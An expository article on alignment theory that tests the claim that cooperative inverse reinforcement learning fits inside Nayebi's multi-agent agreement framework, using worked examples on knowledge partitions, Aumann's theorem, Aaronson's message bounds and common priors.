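# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as agreement between parties with private information

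## Assistance games and agreement protocols

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person without knowing, at first, what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. Such games are also called assistance games.

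Economists and, later, computer scientists used agreement protocols to study what happens when people with different information keep telling each other their estimates of the same quantity. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, turned such a protocol into a general model of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions and values. The version published at the AAAI conference, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), treats CIRL as a special case of the model.

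In a CIRL game, players take actions that earn reward, whereas the parties to an agreement protocol only report numbers to each other until the numbers are close. It is therefore not obvious that such a protocol can stand in for a game about helping someone whose wishes are hidden. Judging that claim requires both definitions in full.

### The assistance game

CIRL takes its name from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behaviour and infers the reward function that the behaviour maximises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify two problems with using this method to build a helpful robot. First, a robot that adopted the inferred reward function as its own would try to get coffee for itself instead of bringing it to its owner. Second, a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible while the robot watches teaches it less than one who explains the steps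 and shows it where the spare supplies are. CIRL addresses both problems by putting the human and the robot in one game and scoring both by the human's reward.

A CIRL game has these parts:

- S, a set of world states. Both players see the current state s.
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the players choose a_H and a_R in state s.
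- Θ, a set of possible reward parameters. The parameter θ that actually applies is the human's private information, and it stays fixed for the whole game.
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward, a number that depends on the state, on both actions and on θ.
- P₀(s₀, θ), a prior probability for each combination of starting state and reward parameter. Both players know this distribution.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

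Play begins with a random draw of s₀ and θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the current state and choose their actions. Each then sees the other's action, both receive the same reward, and the game moves to the next state.

The robot receives the reward only in the sense that it counts towards the robot's score. Under the definition, the robot's choices may depend on past states and actions, but not on rewards. If the robot could observe every reward, it could often solve for θ directly and would have much less to learn from the human.

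The 2016 paper illustrates the definition with office supplies. The world state records how many paperclips and staples the human owns, and the current round. In the first round, the human makes two items in any mixture. In the second, the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. The parameter θ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the human cares for paperclips, so that p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. With θ = 0.8, a batch of 90 paperclips is worth 72, the mixed batch 50 and a batch of 90 staples 18. The robot has to choose without knowing θ. If its average estimate of θ is 1/2, either single-item batch has an expected worth of 45, so the mixed batch, worth 50, is better. Making only paperclips is the best choice only if the estimate is above 5/9.

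A solution of such a game is a pair of policies, one for each player. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history so far, and the human's policy may also use θ. The value of a pair is the expected total of discounted rewards,

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …,

where R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and the expectation runs over everything that P₀ and the transitions leave uncertain. An optimal pair is one with the highest value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are careful to distinguish finding such a pair from "solving" the game in practice. The optimal pair represents the best that the two could do if they settled on their policies together before the human learned θ. Real people and real robots have had no such meeting, and where several optimal pairs exist they may each follow a different one.

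The robot's side of the problem has a simple structure because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other does not. The 2016 paper shows that there is always an optimal pair of policies for which the players need to track only the current state and the robot's belief about θ, which captures everything useful in the history. The human also uses θ itself. In the office-supplies game, the reward is linear in θ, so the robot needs only the mean of its belief, and the CIRL game begins to resemble an exchange of estimates.

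### What each party can tell apart

Agreement theory also starts from a set of states, but it uses the word differently. A state in agreement theory is a full description of everything that matters to the question at hand, and usually nobody can see all of it, whereas both players in a CIRL game see the world state.

Suppose Alice works in a customs office and knows whether a parcel has cleared customs (x = 1) or not (x = 0). Bob drives the van and knows whether the road is open (y = 1) or shut (y = 0). The four possible states, with x written first, are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Both want to estimate the chance that the parcel arrives on time, f = (2x + y)/3, which is 0 if neither condition holds and 1 if both do. The function comes from Aaronson's 2005 study *The Complexity of Agreement*, and the parcel is added here to give it a meaning.

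Alice cannot tell 00 from 01, or 10 from 11, because the states in each pair differ only in the state of the road. Her knowledge therefore divides the four states into two groups, {00, 01} and {10, 11}. This division is called a knowledge partition. Every state belongs to exactly one group, and the agent knows which group contains the true state but cannot distinguish between states within that group. Bob's partition is {00, 10} and {01, 11}. An agent who learns something moves to a finer partition, with smaller groups. The finest partition has one state in each group, so the agent knows the true state, while the coarsest puts all four states in one group, so the agent knows only the set-up.

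Partitions record what the agents can rule out, but the agents also need probabilities to form an estimate. A common prior is a single probability distribution that all the agents start from and update on their own information. Suppose Alice and Bob both give each of the four states a prior probability of 1/4. If the parcel has cleared, Alice averages f over 10 and 11 and estimates 5/6. If it has not, she estimates 1/6. Bob estimates 1/3 if the road is shut and 2/3 if it is open.

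Suppose the true state is 10, meaning the parcel has cleared and the road is shut. Alice's probability is 5/6 and Bob's is 1/3 when they begin to talk.

Alice speaks first and reports 5/6. Bob knows how her partition runs, and so he knows that she would have reported 1/6 in state 00. He strikes that state out. What remains of his group {00, 10} is the single state 10, and his estimate rises to 2/3. The general rule is that the listener keeps those states in his group in which the speaker would have sent the same message:

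Bob's new group = Bob's old group ∩ {states in which Alice's message would have been 5/6}.

Bob then reports 2/3. Had the road been open he would by now have known that both conditions held, and he would have reported 1. Alice strikes out 11, is left with 10 as well, and lowers her estimate from 5/6 to 2/3. Two messages have brought them to the same number. The same calculation for all four states looks like this:

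| True state | f | Alice at the start | Bob at the start | Bob after Alice's message | Alice after Bob's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 11 | 1 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

Neither of them mentioned customs or the road, but each could work out from the other's estimates what the other must have known.

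### Aumann's theorem

The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two Bayesians (agents who update their probabilities by Bayes' rule) cannot "agree to disagree". As *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) states the theorem, if the two have a common and correct prior and their expectations are common knowledge between them, those expectations must be equal. Common knowledge is a strong condition because both must know both expectations, both must know that both know them, and so on without end.

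To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's expectation is p and Bob's is q, and let C be the smallest set of states that the two commonly know to contain the true one. C is made up of whole groups from Alice's partition, since it cannot include one state and leave out another that she cannot tell apart from it. Her average of f is p in each of these groups, so the average of f over all of C is also p. C is also made up of whole groups from Bob's partition, so the same reasoning gives an average of q. Both averages are taken over the same states with the same weights, so p = q.

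That last step depends on the common prior. If Alice and Bob weight the states in C differently, their averages over C can differ.

Under the theorem, agents can agree without having pooled what they know. For example, if the parcel has the same four states but f is 1 when x and y are equal and 0 when they differ, Alice and Bob each estimate 1/2 whatever they see. They agree from the start and learn nothing by exchanging estimates, although either could determine f by seeing the other's information. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question under what circumstances the agreed estimate is approximately correct.

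### How long the conversation lasts

Aumann's theorem describes the agreement agents end up with, but not how long they must talk to reach it. The economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis observed that if the set of states is finite, agents who take turns announcing their current expectations must eventually reach the same number. Aaronson first conjectured that this would take an extremely long time, which would explain why honest people go on disagreeing, but he ended up proving that agreement doesn't have to take that long.

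Aaronson's result replaces exact agreement with approximate agreement. Two agents (ε, δ)-agree if, over states drawn from their common prior, the probability that their expectations differ by more than ε is at most δ. Aaronson proved that two agents with a common prior who take turns announcing their expectations will (ε, δ)-agree after at most 1/(δε²) messages. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.1, that is 1,000 messages. The limit does not depend on the number of states, so it is the same for the four states of the parcel as for a problem in which each agent holds ten thousand bits of private information.

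The bound on the number of steps does not depend on the size of the problem because it comes from one quantity, the average of the square of an agent's estimate over all states. Better-informed estimates spread out towards 0 and 1, which raises this average. Each time somebody speaks, the listener's new average square exceeds the speaker's by exactly the average squared gap between the listener's new estimate and the number just announced. In the parcel example, Alice's average square at the start is 13/36, and after her message Bob's is 14/36. The rise of 1/36 is the square of 1/6, the gap between their estimates in each of the four states. As long as the gap exceeds ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average square by more than δε². Since estimates lie between 0 and 1, their average square cannot exceed 1, so this can continue for at most 1/(δε²) steps.

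The agents also don't need to send precise messages. They can report only whether their estimates are "high", "medium" or "low" compared with what an eavesdropper with no private information would estimate. The number of messages is still of the order of 1/(δε²), though with a far larger constant.

The bound is low because Alice and Bob need only bring their estimates close to each other. By contrast, computing an arbitrary function of two n-bit strings, even approximately, would generally require the holders of the strings to exchange about n bits. The probability δ is calculated under Alice and Bob's shared prior, so the theorem guarantees that they expect to agree. If that prior is badly wrong about the world, they may find themselves in the states to which they had assigned negligible probability.

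### The ⟨M, N, ε, δ⟩ criterion

Nayebi extends this set-up in two directions, to many agents with many questions and to agents who start from different priors. There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M tasks. Each task j has

- a finite state space S_j with D_j states (D, without a subscript, stands for the largest of these when the aim is an upper limit on the number of messages);
- an objective f_j, which assigns every state a number between 0 and 1;
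- for every agent i, a prior P_i,j over the states, which may differ from everyone else's;
- for every agent i and every round t, a knowledge partition Π_i,j,t.

In Nayebi's intended applications, the objectives include helpfulness, honesty and privacy. The states are the prompts a system might receive and the sequences of actions it might produce, and the messages are ratings or preference judgements.

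In each round agents send messages between 0 and 1, typically their current expectation of f_j. The others refine their partitions in the way that Bob did. The process stops after some round T at which, for every pair of agents i and k and for every task j,

Pr( | E_i(f_j | Π_i,j,T) − E_k(f_j | Π_k,j,T) | ≤ ε_j ) > 1 − δ_j.

Here E_i(f_j | Π_i,j,T) is agent i's expectation of objective f_j, given its own prior and what its partition lets it distinguish at time T. For every objective, any two agents' expectations must be within ε_j of each other with probability above 1 − δ_j. The Alice and Bob example has one objective (M = 1) and two agents (N = 2). Before either speaks, their estimates are 1/2 apart in two of the four states and 1/6 apart in the other two. After Alice's message, they are 1/6 apart in all four. The conversation could stop there with a tolerance of 0.2, but a tolerance of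 0.1 requires Bob's reply.

Aaronson takes the probability over the shared prior. Nayebi's formula doesn't specify the distribution, and agents with different priors may assign different probabilities to the same event, so the criterion is incomplete without specifying whose probability to use. Nayebi's protocol suggests using the common prior that its agents eventually adopt. They first exchange messages until their partitions and beliefs are compatible with some common prior, then adopt that prior and continue as in Aaronson's version.

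Different priors are sometimes harmless. Suppose Bob thinks customs is slow and gives x = 1 a probability of 1/4, while Alice still gives it 1/2. In state 10 he starts from 1/6 instead of 1/3, but he still learns from Alice's message that the parcel has cleared, and both finish at 2/3 as before. Once the messages had identified the state, the difference in priors no longer affected their estimates.

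In other cases the disagreement never ends. If Alice and Bob keep the same priors but neither sees anything, each has a single group of four states, and Alice's expectation of f is 1/2 while Bob's is 1/3. Bob learns nothing about the parcel when Alice reports 1/2, because she would have reported 1/2 in every state, and Alice learns nothing from his reply for the same reason. They stay 1/6 apart, and repeating the search for a common prior never succeeds. Nayebi's general convergence theorem makes no exception for this case. Under the refinement rule given above, it needs either an exception or agents who are willing to drop their priors for some reason other than evidence. CIRL games avoid this problem because both players start from the same P₀.

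The framework assumes that the agents' partitions are common knowledge, even where their priors differ. Each agent knows every agent's partition, knows that the others know it, and so on. Slides for Nayebi's June 2026 talk of the same title summarize this as "Common Knowledge (not common priors!)". Without this assumption, the messages would be useless. Bob could rule out state 00 only because he knew what Alice would have reported there. To know that, he needed her prior as well as her partition, since the figure of 1/6 depends on both.

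Aaronson gives the usual defence of the assumption, which is that a proper description of a state includes what is in the agents' heads, so anyone who considers a state also considers what each agent knows in it. He also raises, but does not resolve, the objection that an agent reasoning about every possible condition of its own memory and the other's would seem to need more memory than it has. For a person and a machine, the assumption means that each can say what the other would report in every possible situation, even if neither knows which situation they are in.

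## How an assistance game is translated into an agreement problem

The earliest version of Nayebi's paper, from February 2025, sets out a translation of CIRL into the agreement framework in its Remark 2. Nayebi matches the parts of the two models like this:

- The human and the robot are the two agents, and there is one task (N = 2, M = 1).
- The state space contains every combination of a world state, a human action and a robot action, S × A_H × A_R.
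- The objective f is the reward that both players receive.
- The messages are the players' current expectations of that reward.
- Belief updating in CIRL becomes the refinement of knowledge partitions.
- The common prior is CIRL's initial distribution P₀.

The office-supplies game is small enough to test these lines one by one. In that game θ can be any number from 0 to 1, but the agreement framework requires a finite state space, so we restrict θ to the eight values 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, all equally likely. Objectives must lie between 0 and 1, so we divide every reward by 90, the most that any batch can be worth. A batch of 90 paperclips is then worth θ, the mixed batch 5/9 and a batch of 90 staples 1 − θ.

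The first line is right because a CIRL game has two players and one reward function. The line about belief updating holds if what the human knows fully determines her action. When the robot sees her make two paperclips, it rules out every θ for which she would have made something else, just as Bob ruled out state 00.

People also slip, so suppose the human makes two of the item she prefers nine times out of ten, and two of the other item the rest of the time. On seeing two paperclips, the robot should raise its probability that she prefers paperclips from 1/2 to 9/10, but it cannot rule out any value of θ. Refining a partition can't represent this update, because it only rules states out. The usual remedy is to include in the state whether she slipped. The robot can then rule out "prefers paperclips and slipped" and "prefers staples and did not slip". The remaining states are "prefers paperclips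 and did not slip", with prior probability 0.45, and "prefers staples and slipped", with prior probability 0.05, which gives the correct 9/10. This remedy doubles the number of states.

The remaining lines have more serious problems.

### The missing reward parameter

The reward depends on θ, but the translated state space leaves θ out. An objective must assign one number to each state, so the reward cannot serve as an objective until someone decides how to handle θ.

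Fixing θ at its true value would leave the robot nothing to learn from the human, because all agents in the framework share the same function f. If θ were 6/7, for example, the robot would already know that the paperclip batch is worth 6/7 and the staple batch 1/7.

Another option is to average over θ. Both single-item batches are then worth 1/2, and the human knows that one of them is worth 6/7 to her but cannot express this. Separate objectives for the human and the robot would preserve the difference, but the framework has one objective per task. A listener can draw conclusions from a reported expectation only if he knows which function the speaker was averaging.

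The knowledge partitions also omit the human's private information, which is the reason for playing the game. Both players in a CIRL game see the world state and, after they move, both actions. Every component of the translated state is therefore public, so each group in either player's partition contains a single state, and the players agree before anyone sends a message.

Later in the framework, Nayebi analyses agents with limited computing power, who have no explicit description of the objective or the probabilities. This part makes sense for CIRL only if θ belongs to the state. In the AAAI text, Nayebi requires every such agent, human or AI, to be able to evaluate f at any state and to sample from any other agent's prior. He compares this to CIRL on the grounds that somebody can verify the outcome of a task without specifying each intermediate step.

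If states leave out θ and f is the human's true reward, a robot that can evaluate f doesn't need the human. It can evaluate the three batches, obtain 6/7, 5/9 and 1/7, and start making paperclips. CIRL rules this out because the robot's choices may not depend on observed rewards. If θ is part of the state, evaluating f is harmless, because the robot can work out what a batch would be worth if θ were 6/7, or any of the other seven values, without knowing which value is correct.

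The correction increases the number of states. A game with ten world states, three actions for each player and eight possible values of θ has 10 × 3 × 3 = 90 states under the original translation and 90 × 8 = 720 under the corrected one.

### Actions as facts and actions as choices

The translation still fails after adding θ, because the state still includes the robot's own action. Agents assign probabilities to states and average over them, so a robot about to choose a batch would have to treat its own choice as unknown and estimate the reward by averaging over all the choices it might make.

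Suppose both players give each batch a probability of 1/3. For a human who knows θ, the expected reward is

(θ + 5/9 + (1 − θ)) / 3 = 14/27,

or about 0.52. The two terms in θ cancel, so she reports 14/27 whatever she wants. The robot, which does not know θ, also reports 14/27. They agree exactly, for all eight values of θ, before the first message, and the robot still has no idea which batch to make. The cancellation is exact only because paperclips and staples mirror each other in this game. With other rewards the average would usually carry some information about θ, but it would still run together the three figures that the robot needs to compare.

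Putting actions into the state is natural in Nayebi's main application, where human raters and AI systems score something a system has already done, such as an answer to a prompt. The action is fixed, and the open question is how good it was. The translation treats a CIRL game as if it were over and the players were grading it, but a player in the middle of the game still has to decide what to do next.

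### The prior

The initial distribution P₀ in a CIRL game covers starting states and values of θ, but the translated state space consists of world states and actions. Only the world state appears in both, so P₀ cannot serve as the prior for the translated problem without modification. It assigns no probabilities to actions, and those probabilities depend on the players' policies, which solving the game is supposed to produce.

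If the human and the robot fill this gap with different guesses, they no longer have a common prior, and it is again unclear whose probability of agreement has to exceed 1 − δ. Suppose their expectations are more than ε apart only if the human makes two staples in the first round. Her prior probability for that is 5%, and the robot's is 20%. With δ = 0.1, they have reached agreement according to her prior but not according to the robot's.

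### A repaired translation

All three problems disappear for a single decision if we define the state as the world state together with θ and give each robot action its own objective.

- A state is a pair (s, θ).
- The common prior is P₀, which is a distribution over exactly these pairs.
- The human's partition has one state in each group. The robot's has one group for each world state, containing every possible θ.
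- For each robot action a there is an objective f_a, the reward to expect if the robot does a.

The reward may also depend on what the human does at the same moment, so f_a averages over her action:

f_a(s, θ) = Σ π_H(a_H | s, θ) · R(s, a_H, a; θ).

The sum runs over the human's possible actions a_H, and π_H(a_H | s, θ) is the probability that she takes a_H in world state s when the reward parameter is θ. The repaired translation therefore requires a description of how the human behaves, unlike the original. In the second round of the office-supplies game, only the robot acts, so the sum disappears and the objectives are θ, 5/9 and 1 − θ.

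Before hearing anything, the robot expects a reward of 1/2 from the paperclip batch, 5/9 from the mixed batch and 1/2 from the staple batch. A human with θ = 6/7 expects 6/7, 5/9 and 1/7 from the same batches. The players now discuss a separate question for each robot action, which is how much reward that action would bring. Neither player has to assign a probability to the action, and the robot can compare the three expected rewards and choose the action with the largest.

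The game with ten world states, three actions for each player and eight values of θ now has 10 × 8 = 80 states and three objectives. Writing the objectives out in full takes 240 numbers, compared with 720 for the translation that merely adds θ, because this translation averages over the human's three actions. However, the players must now agree on three objectives instead of one, and Nayebi's bounds on the length of the conversation depend on the number of objectives as well as the number of states.

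All the objectives have to use the same scale. Nayebi notes that any function on a finite state space can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. This is harmless for one objective, but if each f_a were rescaled separately, their values could no longer be compared. For example, if each objective were divided by its own maximum, a batch of ten paperclips, worth 10θ, would look as good as a batch of ninety.

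Games with more than one decision are harder to translate. CIRL players maximise the discounted total of all rewards, so f_a has to be the expected total if the robot does a now and both players continue from there. If each reward is between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the total can reach 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and multiplying it by 1 − γ = 0.1 rescales it to between 0 and 1. A tolerance of ε = 0.05 on the rescaled objective then allows a gap of 0.5 in the original total, which is half the maximum reward for a single step.

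The phrase "carry on from there" is a bigger problem than the scale. What the players earn later depends on their later policies, so one has to know those policies before writing down f_a. But finding good policies is the whole task in a CIRL game. If the game has a fixed last round, one can start there and work backwards, but this takes a separate agreement problem for every round and every belief about θ that the robot might hold by then, which is a much larger construction than the six lines of Remark 2.

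The AAAI text suggests another way to include choices. Agents who care more about the best action than about exact expectations can use an objective that is 1 when an action is optimal and 0 otherwise. In the office-supplies game, the paperclip batch is optimal for the four values of θ from 4/7 upwards, the staple batch is optimal for the four from 3/7 downwards, and the mixed batch is optimal for none. An uninformed robot would therefore assign an expectation of 1/2 to each of the paperclip and staple batches and 0 to the mixed batch, even though the mixed batch has the highest expected reward when θ is unknown. The optimality objective is thus misleading until the robot has learned enough from the human.

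### CIRL in the AAAI comparison table

The AAAI text has no counterpart to Remark 2. In its place, Nayebi compares eight frameworks on ten properties and gives his own a tick for all ten. CIRL gets four ticks and six crosses. He explains two of the crosses in the prose, those for the common prior and for histories. Readers have to judge the other four against the definition of a CIRL game.

| Property | CIRL in the AAAI table | Comparison with the definition of a CIRL game |
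|---|---|---|
| Works without a common prior | no | Both players start from P₀. |
| Allows approximate agreement | yes | The definition has no agreement condition. A pair of policies can come close to the highest value, which is a different kind of approximation. |
| Several objectives | no | There is one reward function, though it may weigh several goods, as θ weighs paperclips against staples. |
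| Several agents | no | There is one human and one robot. |
| Rich histories | no | Nayebi points to a Markov assumption, but the players' policies may use the whole history. |
| Computationally bounded agents | yes | The definition puts no limit on the players' computing power. |
| Unequal costs for different agents | no | There is no separate account of costs, but the reward can include them. |
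| Noisy messages or judgements | yes | A human policy may be random, and the robot can allow for this if it knows the policy. |
| Upper bounds, in the form of algorithms | yes | The game reduces to a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see everything. |
| Lower bounds | no | The definition does not count messages. |

The cross for unequal costs is too harsh. The reward in a CIRL game depends on the human's action, so a designer who values the human's time can reduce the reward whenever she stops to explain. Both players then have a reason to keep explanations short. The tick for bounded agents is generous, since the optimal pair of policies is the one with the highest value, however long it takes to compute.

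The cross for several agents is correct for the 2016 definition, but it hides a distinction that matters for alignment, between adding players who want the same thing and adding humans who want different things. Adding robots, or humans who want the same thing, is easy because all the players can still share one reward. But suppose one office worker has θ = 6/7 and another has θ = 1/7. If the robot weights them equally, each single-item batch is worth 1/2 on average and the mixed batch 5/9, so it makes the mixed batch. If the first worker's weight is three quarters, paperclips are worth 19/28, or about 0.68, so the robot makes paperclips. Somebody has to choose the weights before there is a shared reward, and the definition of a CIRL game doesn't specify how to choose them.

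The workers may also stop being honest. Under equal weights, the first worker can claim that θ is 1. The robot then values paperclips at (1 + 1/7)/2 = 4/7, slightly more than 5/9, and makes a batch worth 6/7 to her rather than one worth 5/9. She therefore has an incentive to exaggerate that a player who shared the robot's reward would not have.

The agreement framework's support for several agents does not settle this either, because it means only that any number of agents can report their expectations of the same objectives. With three batches and two workers, there are six objectives, each representing what one batch is worth to one worker. The workers and the robot might agree perfectly on all six and still not know which batch to make.

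### Encoding and special cases

In *⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement*, a wiki entry last edited in December, Nayebi (2025) still claims that the framework "encompasses" CIRL and two other proposals for supervising AI systems, debate and iterated amplification. The AAAI text says that the framework subsumes every alignment model in the paper's table. It also argues that the framework can "absorb any previous protocol" because it works with numerical rewards, as most practical work on AI safety does.

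The table alone does not show that one framework generalises another. Aaronson's agreement framework has every tick that CIRL has, plus three more (for several agents, rich histories and lower bounds), but CIRL is not a special case of it, because Aaronson's framework contains no actions or rewards.

A common numerical form shows that a CIRL game can be encoded as an agreement problem, meaning that its parts can be written in the framework's vocabulary. This encoding does not guarantee that the solutions correspond. For the game to be a special case of an agreement problem, solving either one must also solve the other.

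Under the original translation, the human and the robot can agree without solving the assistance game. Even with θ added to the state, both report 14/27 at the start, which satisfies the agreement criterion for any ε and δ, but the robot has learned nothing about which batch to make.

Even under the repaired translation, the players can also solve the game without reaching agreement. Suppose the human's first-round action tells the robot only whether θ is above or below 1/2. The robot can then make the best batch in all eight cases. If θ is above 1/2, it is 4/7, 5/7, 6/7 or 1, and the robot expects the paperclip batch to be worth the average of these, 11/14. The human expects it to be worth exactly θ. Their expectations differ by 1/14 for the two middle values and 3/14 for the outer two, and the same holds when θ is below 1/2. With a tolerance of 0.1, their expectations are therefore close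 in only four of the eight cases. The criterion with δ = 0.1 requires them to be close with probability above 0.9, so the players would have to keep communicating even though the robot has nothing useful left to learn.

Under the repaired translation, agreement is sufficient for making a single decision well. The human knows the state, so her expectations of the three objectives are the true values. If the robot's expectations are close to hers on all three, the batch it rates highest is nearly the best one. But agreement isn't necessary for a good decision, so the minimum number of messages needed to reach agreement may exceed the number needed to play the assistance game well.

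## What agreement amounts to when only the human knows the reward

Under the repaired translation, the human in a CIRL game knows everything that bears on the reward. She and the robot both see the world state, but only she knows θ, so the robot has nothing to tell her. When private information is one-sided like this, agreement guarantees far more than it does in general and takes far fewer messages to reach.

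In a smaller example than the office supplies one, a household robot can serve tea, coffee or water. The reward parameter is T if the human wants tea and C if the human wants coffee, and the prior gives each value probability 1/2.

| Drink | Worth if θ = T | Worth if θ = C | Robot's expectation at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Coffee | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Water | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

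Nothing else varies, so there are only two states. The human's partition separates them, and the robot's puts them in the same group. There are three objectives, one for each drink.

### Agreeing with someone who knows the answer

Each of the human's groups contains one state, so her expectation of an objective is simply its value in that state:

E_H(f_a | Π_H) = f_a(s, θ).

The agreement criterion requires the robot's expectation to be within ε of the human's. Since the human's expectation is the true value, agreement means the robot is within ε of the true value. The probability that they fail to agree is therefore the probability that the robot is wrong by more than ε.

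The "true value" is the expected reward given everything the human and the robot know between them. If the kettle breaks one time in fifty and neither can predict when, f_a averages the reward over the times it breaks and the times it works.

The argument still works if the human is slightly wrong about the reward. Suppose she expects the tea to be worth 1 to her, but it has gone stale and is worth only 0.9. A robot whose expectation is within ε of hers is then within ε + 0.1 of the truth. In general, the robot's error is at most the human's error plus the gap between their expectations.

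Nayebi deliberately defines safety relative to the human, so an AI system is aligned if it agrees with her, whatever her preferences are. When she knows the true values of the objectives, this definition gives the robot the right target. The definition is weaker when she knows what she wants but not what the robot's actions will cause, because the robot can agree with her and share her mistake.

### One report for each objective

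Suppose θ = T and the human reports that tea is worth 1. The robot knows she would have reported 0 if θ were C, so it rules out C.

The same thing happens with any objective. After an exact report of v, the robot keeps only the states in which f_a equals v, so its average of f_a is v however it weights those states. One message therefore always produces exact agreement, with ε = 0 and δ = 0. Aaronson's general limit was 1,000 messages for a tolerance of ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of δ = 0.1.

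The robot has no reason to reply, because it would only repeat the human's figure and she has no uncertainty left to resolve. Later messages can't undo the agreement, because they only remove states from a set on which f_a is already constant.

A report settles the objective it is about, but it may not reveal θ. If the human reports that water is worth 0.6, the robot learns nothing about tea or coffee. In the office-supplies game, a report on the paperclip batch identifies θ exactly, but a report on the mixed batch is 5/9 whatever θ is. The human never has to send more than one report for each action, and a well-chosen question can make the other reports unnecessary. Nayebi's algorithm doesn't take this shortcut. It works through the objectives one at a time and keeps a separate partition for each, so the human would still report the value of coffee after her report on tea had made that unnecessary.

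All of this assumes that she reports her expectations exactly and without bias.

### Why a common prior costs nothing

In the general agreement framework, agents with different priors have to exchange messages until their beliefs fit some common prior, and this can take a long time when there are many states. Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* shows that agents get closer to having a common prior as their partitions become finer. When only one agent has private information, the agents are already close enough to a common prior before they exchange any messages.

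Hellman and Samet (2012), in *How common are common priors?*, hold the agents' partitions fixed, vary their beliefs, and ask how many of the possible combinations of beliefs could have come from a common prior. Nayebi uses their work to state a test that involves only counting groups. Any beliefs that the agents hold have a common prior if

|Π_1| + |Π_2| + … + |Π_N| = (N − 1)D + |C|.

Here |Π_i| is the number of groups in agent i's partition, D is the number of states, and C is the finest common coarsening of the partitions, which divides the states into the smallest possible groups without splitting any agent's group. The group in C that contains the true state is the smallest set of states that the agents commonly know to contain it, as in the proof of Aumann's theorem.

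In an assistance game with W world states, the human has D groups and the robot has W. Each of her groups lies inside one of the robot's, so the finest common coarsening is the robot's own partition, and |C| = W. The left side of the equation is D + W, and with two agents the right side is too. In the drinks example, both sides are 2 + 1 = 3. In a game with ten world states and eight values of θ, both are 80 + 10 = 90.

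The count works because a common prior has to reproduce every agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent gives the three states in one group probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Any common prior must then make the first state twice as likely as the second, and the second exactly as likely as the third. A group of k states imposes k − 1 such ratios, so an agent with |Π_i| groups imposes D − |Π_i|, and all N agents together impose

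ND − (|Π_1| + |Π_2| + … + |Π_N|).

Determining the relative probabilities inside every group of C takes only D − |C| ratios. The equation holds exactly when the agents impose that many. The ratios are then just enough to link the states in each group, so none can contradict the others. If the agents impose more, at least one ratio can also be derived from the others, and the derived value may conflict with the imposed one.

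Each of the human's groups in an assistance game has only one state, so all the ratios come from the robot's beliefs, and the robot's prior can serve as the common prior. Conditioned on θ = T, that prior gives T a probability of 1, which is what a human who wants tea believes.

This is true even if she used to think that nine people in ten prefer tea, while the robot thinks that half do. Once she knows her own taste, the nine-in-ten figure no longer affects anything she reports. In the parcel example, Bob needed Alice's prior to interpret her estimate of 5/6 because she had averaged over two states. The human's report that tea is worth 1 involves no such average, so the robot can interpret it without knowing her prior.

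Nayebi's comparison table marks CIRL with a cross for assuming a common prior. That assumption hardly matters for a single decision with direct reports.

A robot's prior that gives the true θ a probability of zero still matters. Suppose the designer never considered people who want tea, so the robot is certain of C. The two sides of the equation are still equal, since the count depends only on the partitions. The robot's prior still fits the beliefs of a human who wants coffee, but fitting it to the beliefs of one who wants tea would require conditioning on an event of probability zero, which is undefined. If she reports that tea is worth 1, the robot has to rule out every state it considered possible, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine what it should believe next.

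The agreement criterion may fail to reveal the problem. Under the robot's prior, the two parties are certain to agree before anyone speaks. Under a prior with even odds, they agree with probability 1/2, and in the other half of cases the robot confidently serves coffee to someone who places no value on it. Giving every θ on the list some positive probability prevents this, but it doesn't help with a θ the designer left out.

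### Why one objective is too few

Nayebi's original translation has one objective, the shared reward. Suppose this means the reward from whatever the robot currently plans to do. With even odds on T and C, the robot plans to serve water. Both parties expect a reward of 0.6, so they meet the agreement criterion with ε = 0 and δ = 0 without communicating. The robot then serves water when it could have served a drink worth 1, and the human loses 0.4.

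The robot and the human agreed only that water is worth 0.6, and the robot is right about that. The problem is that the objective doesn't cover tea and coffee.

Other choices of a single objective can fail in the same way. The worth of the best available drink is 1 whether θ is T or C, so the parties would agree on it immediately, and the robot still wouldn't know which drink is best. The worth of tea would be a good choice, because a report on it reveals θ. But choosing it requires knowing in advance which objective distinguishes the possible values of θ, and with a longer menu there may be no single drink whose worth distinguishes them all.

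If every action has its own objective, accuracy does limit the loss. Write q_a for the robot's expectation of action a and f_a for its true worth, and suppose that they differ by at most ε for every action. Let b be the action that the robot chooses, which is the one with the highest q, and let a* be the action that is really best. Then

f_a* ≤ q_a* + ε ≤ q_b + ε ≤ f_b + 2ε.

The first and last steps use the robot's accuracy on a* and b, and the middle step holds because the robot rated b at least as highly as a*. So the chosen action is worth at most 2ε less than the best one.

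No smaller limit holds in general. If two drinks are worth 0.6 and 0.4 and the robot values both at 0.5, its error on each is only 0.1, but it may pick the worse one and lose 0.2. If the best action is worth more than any other by over 2ε, the robot always chooses it. In the drinks example, tea or coffee is worth 0.4 more than water, so the robot always chooses correctly when ε is below 0.2.

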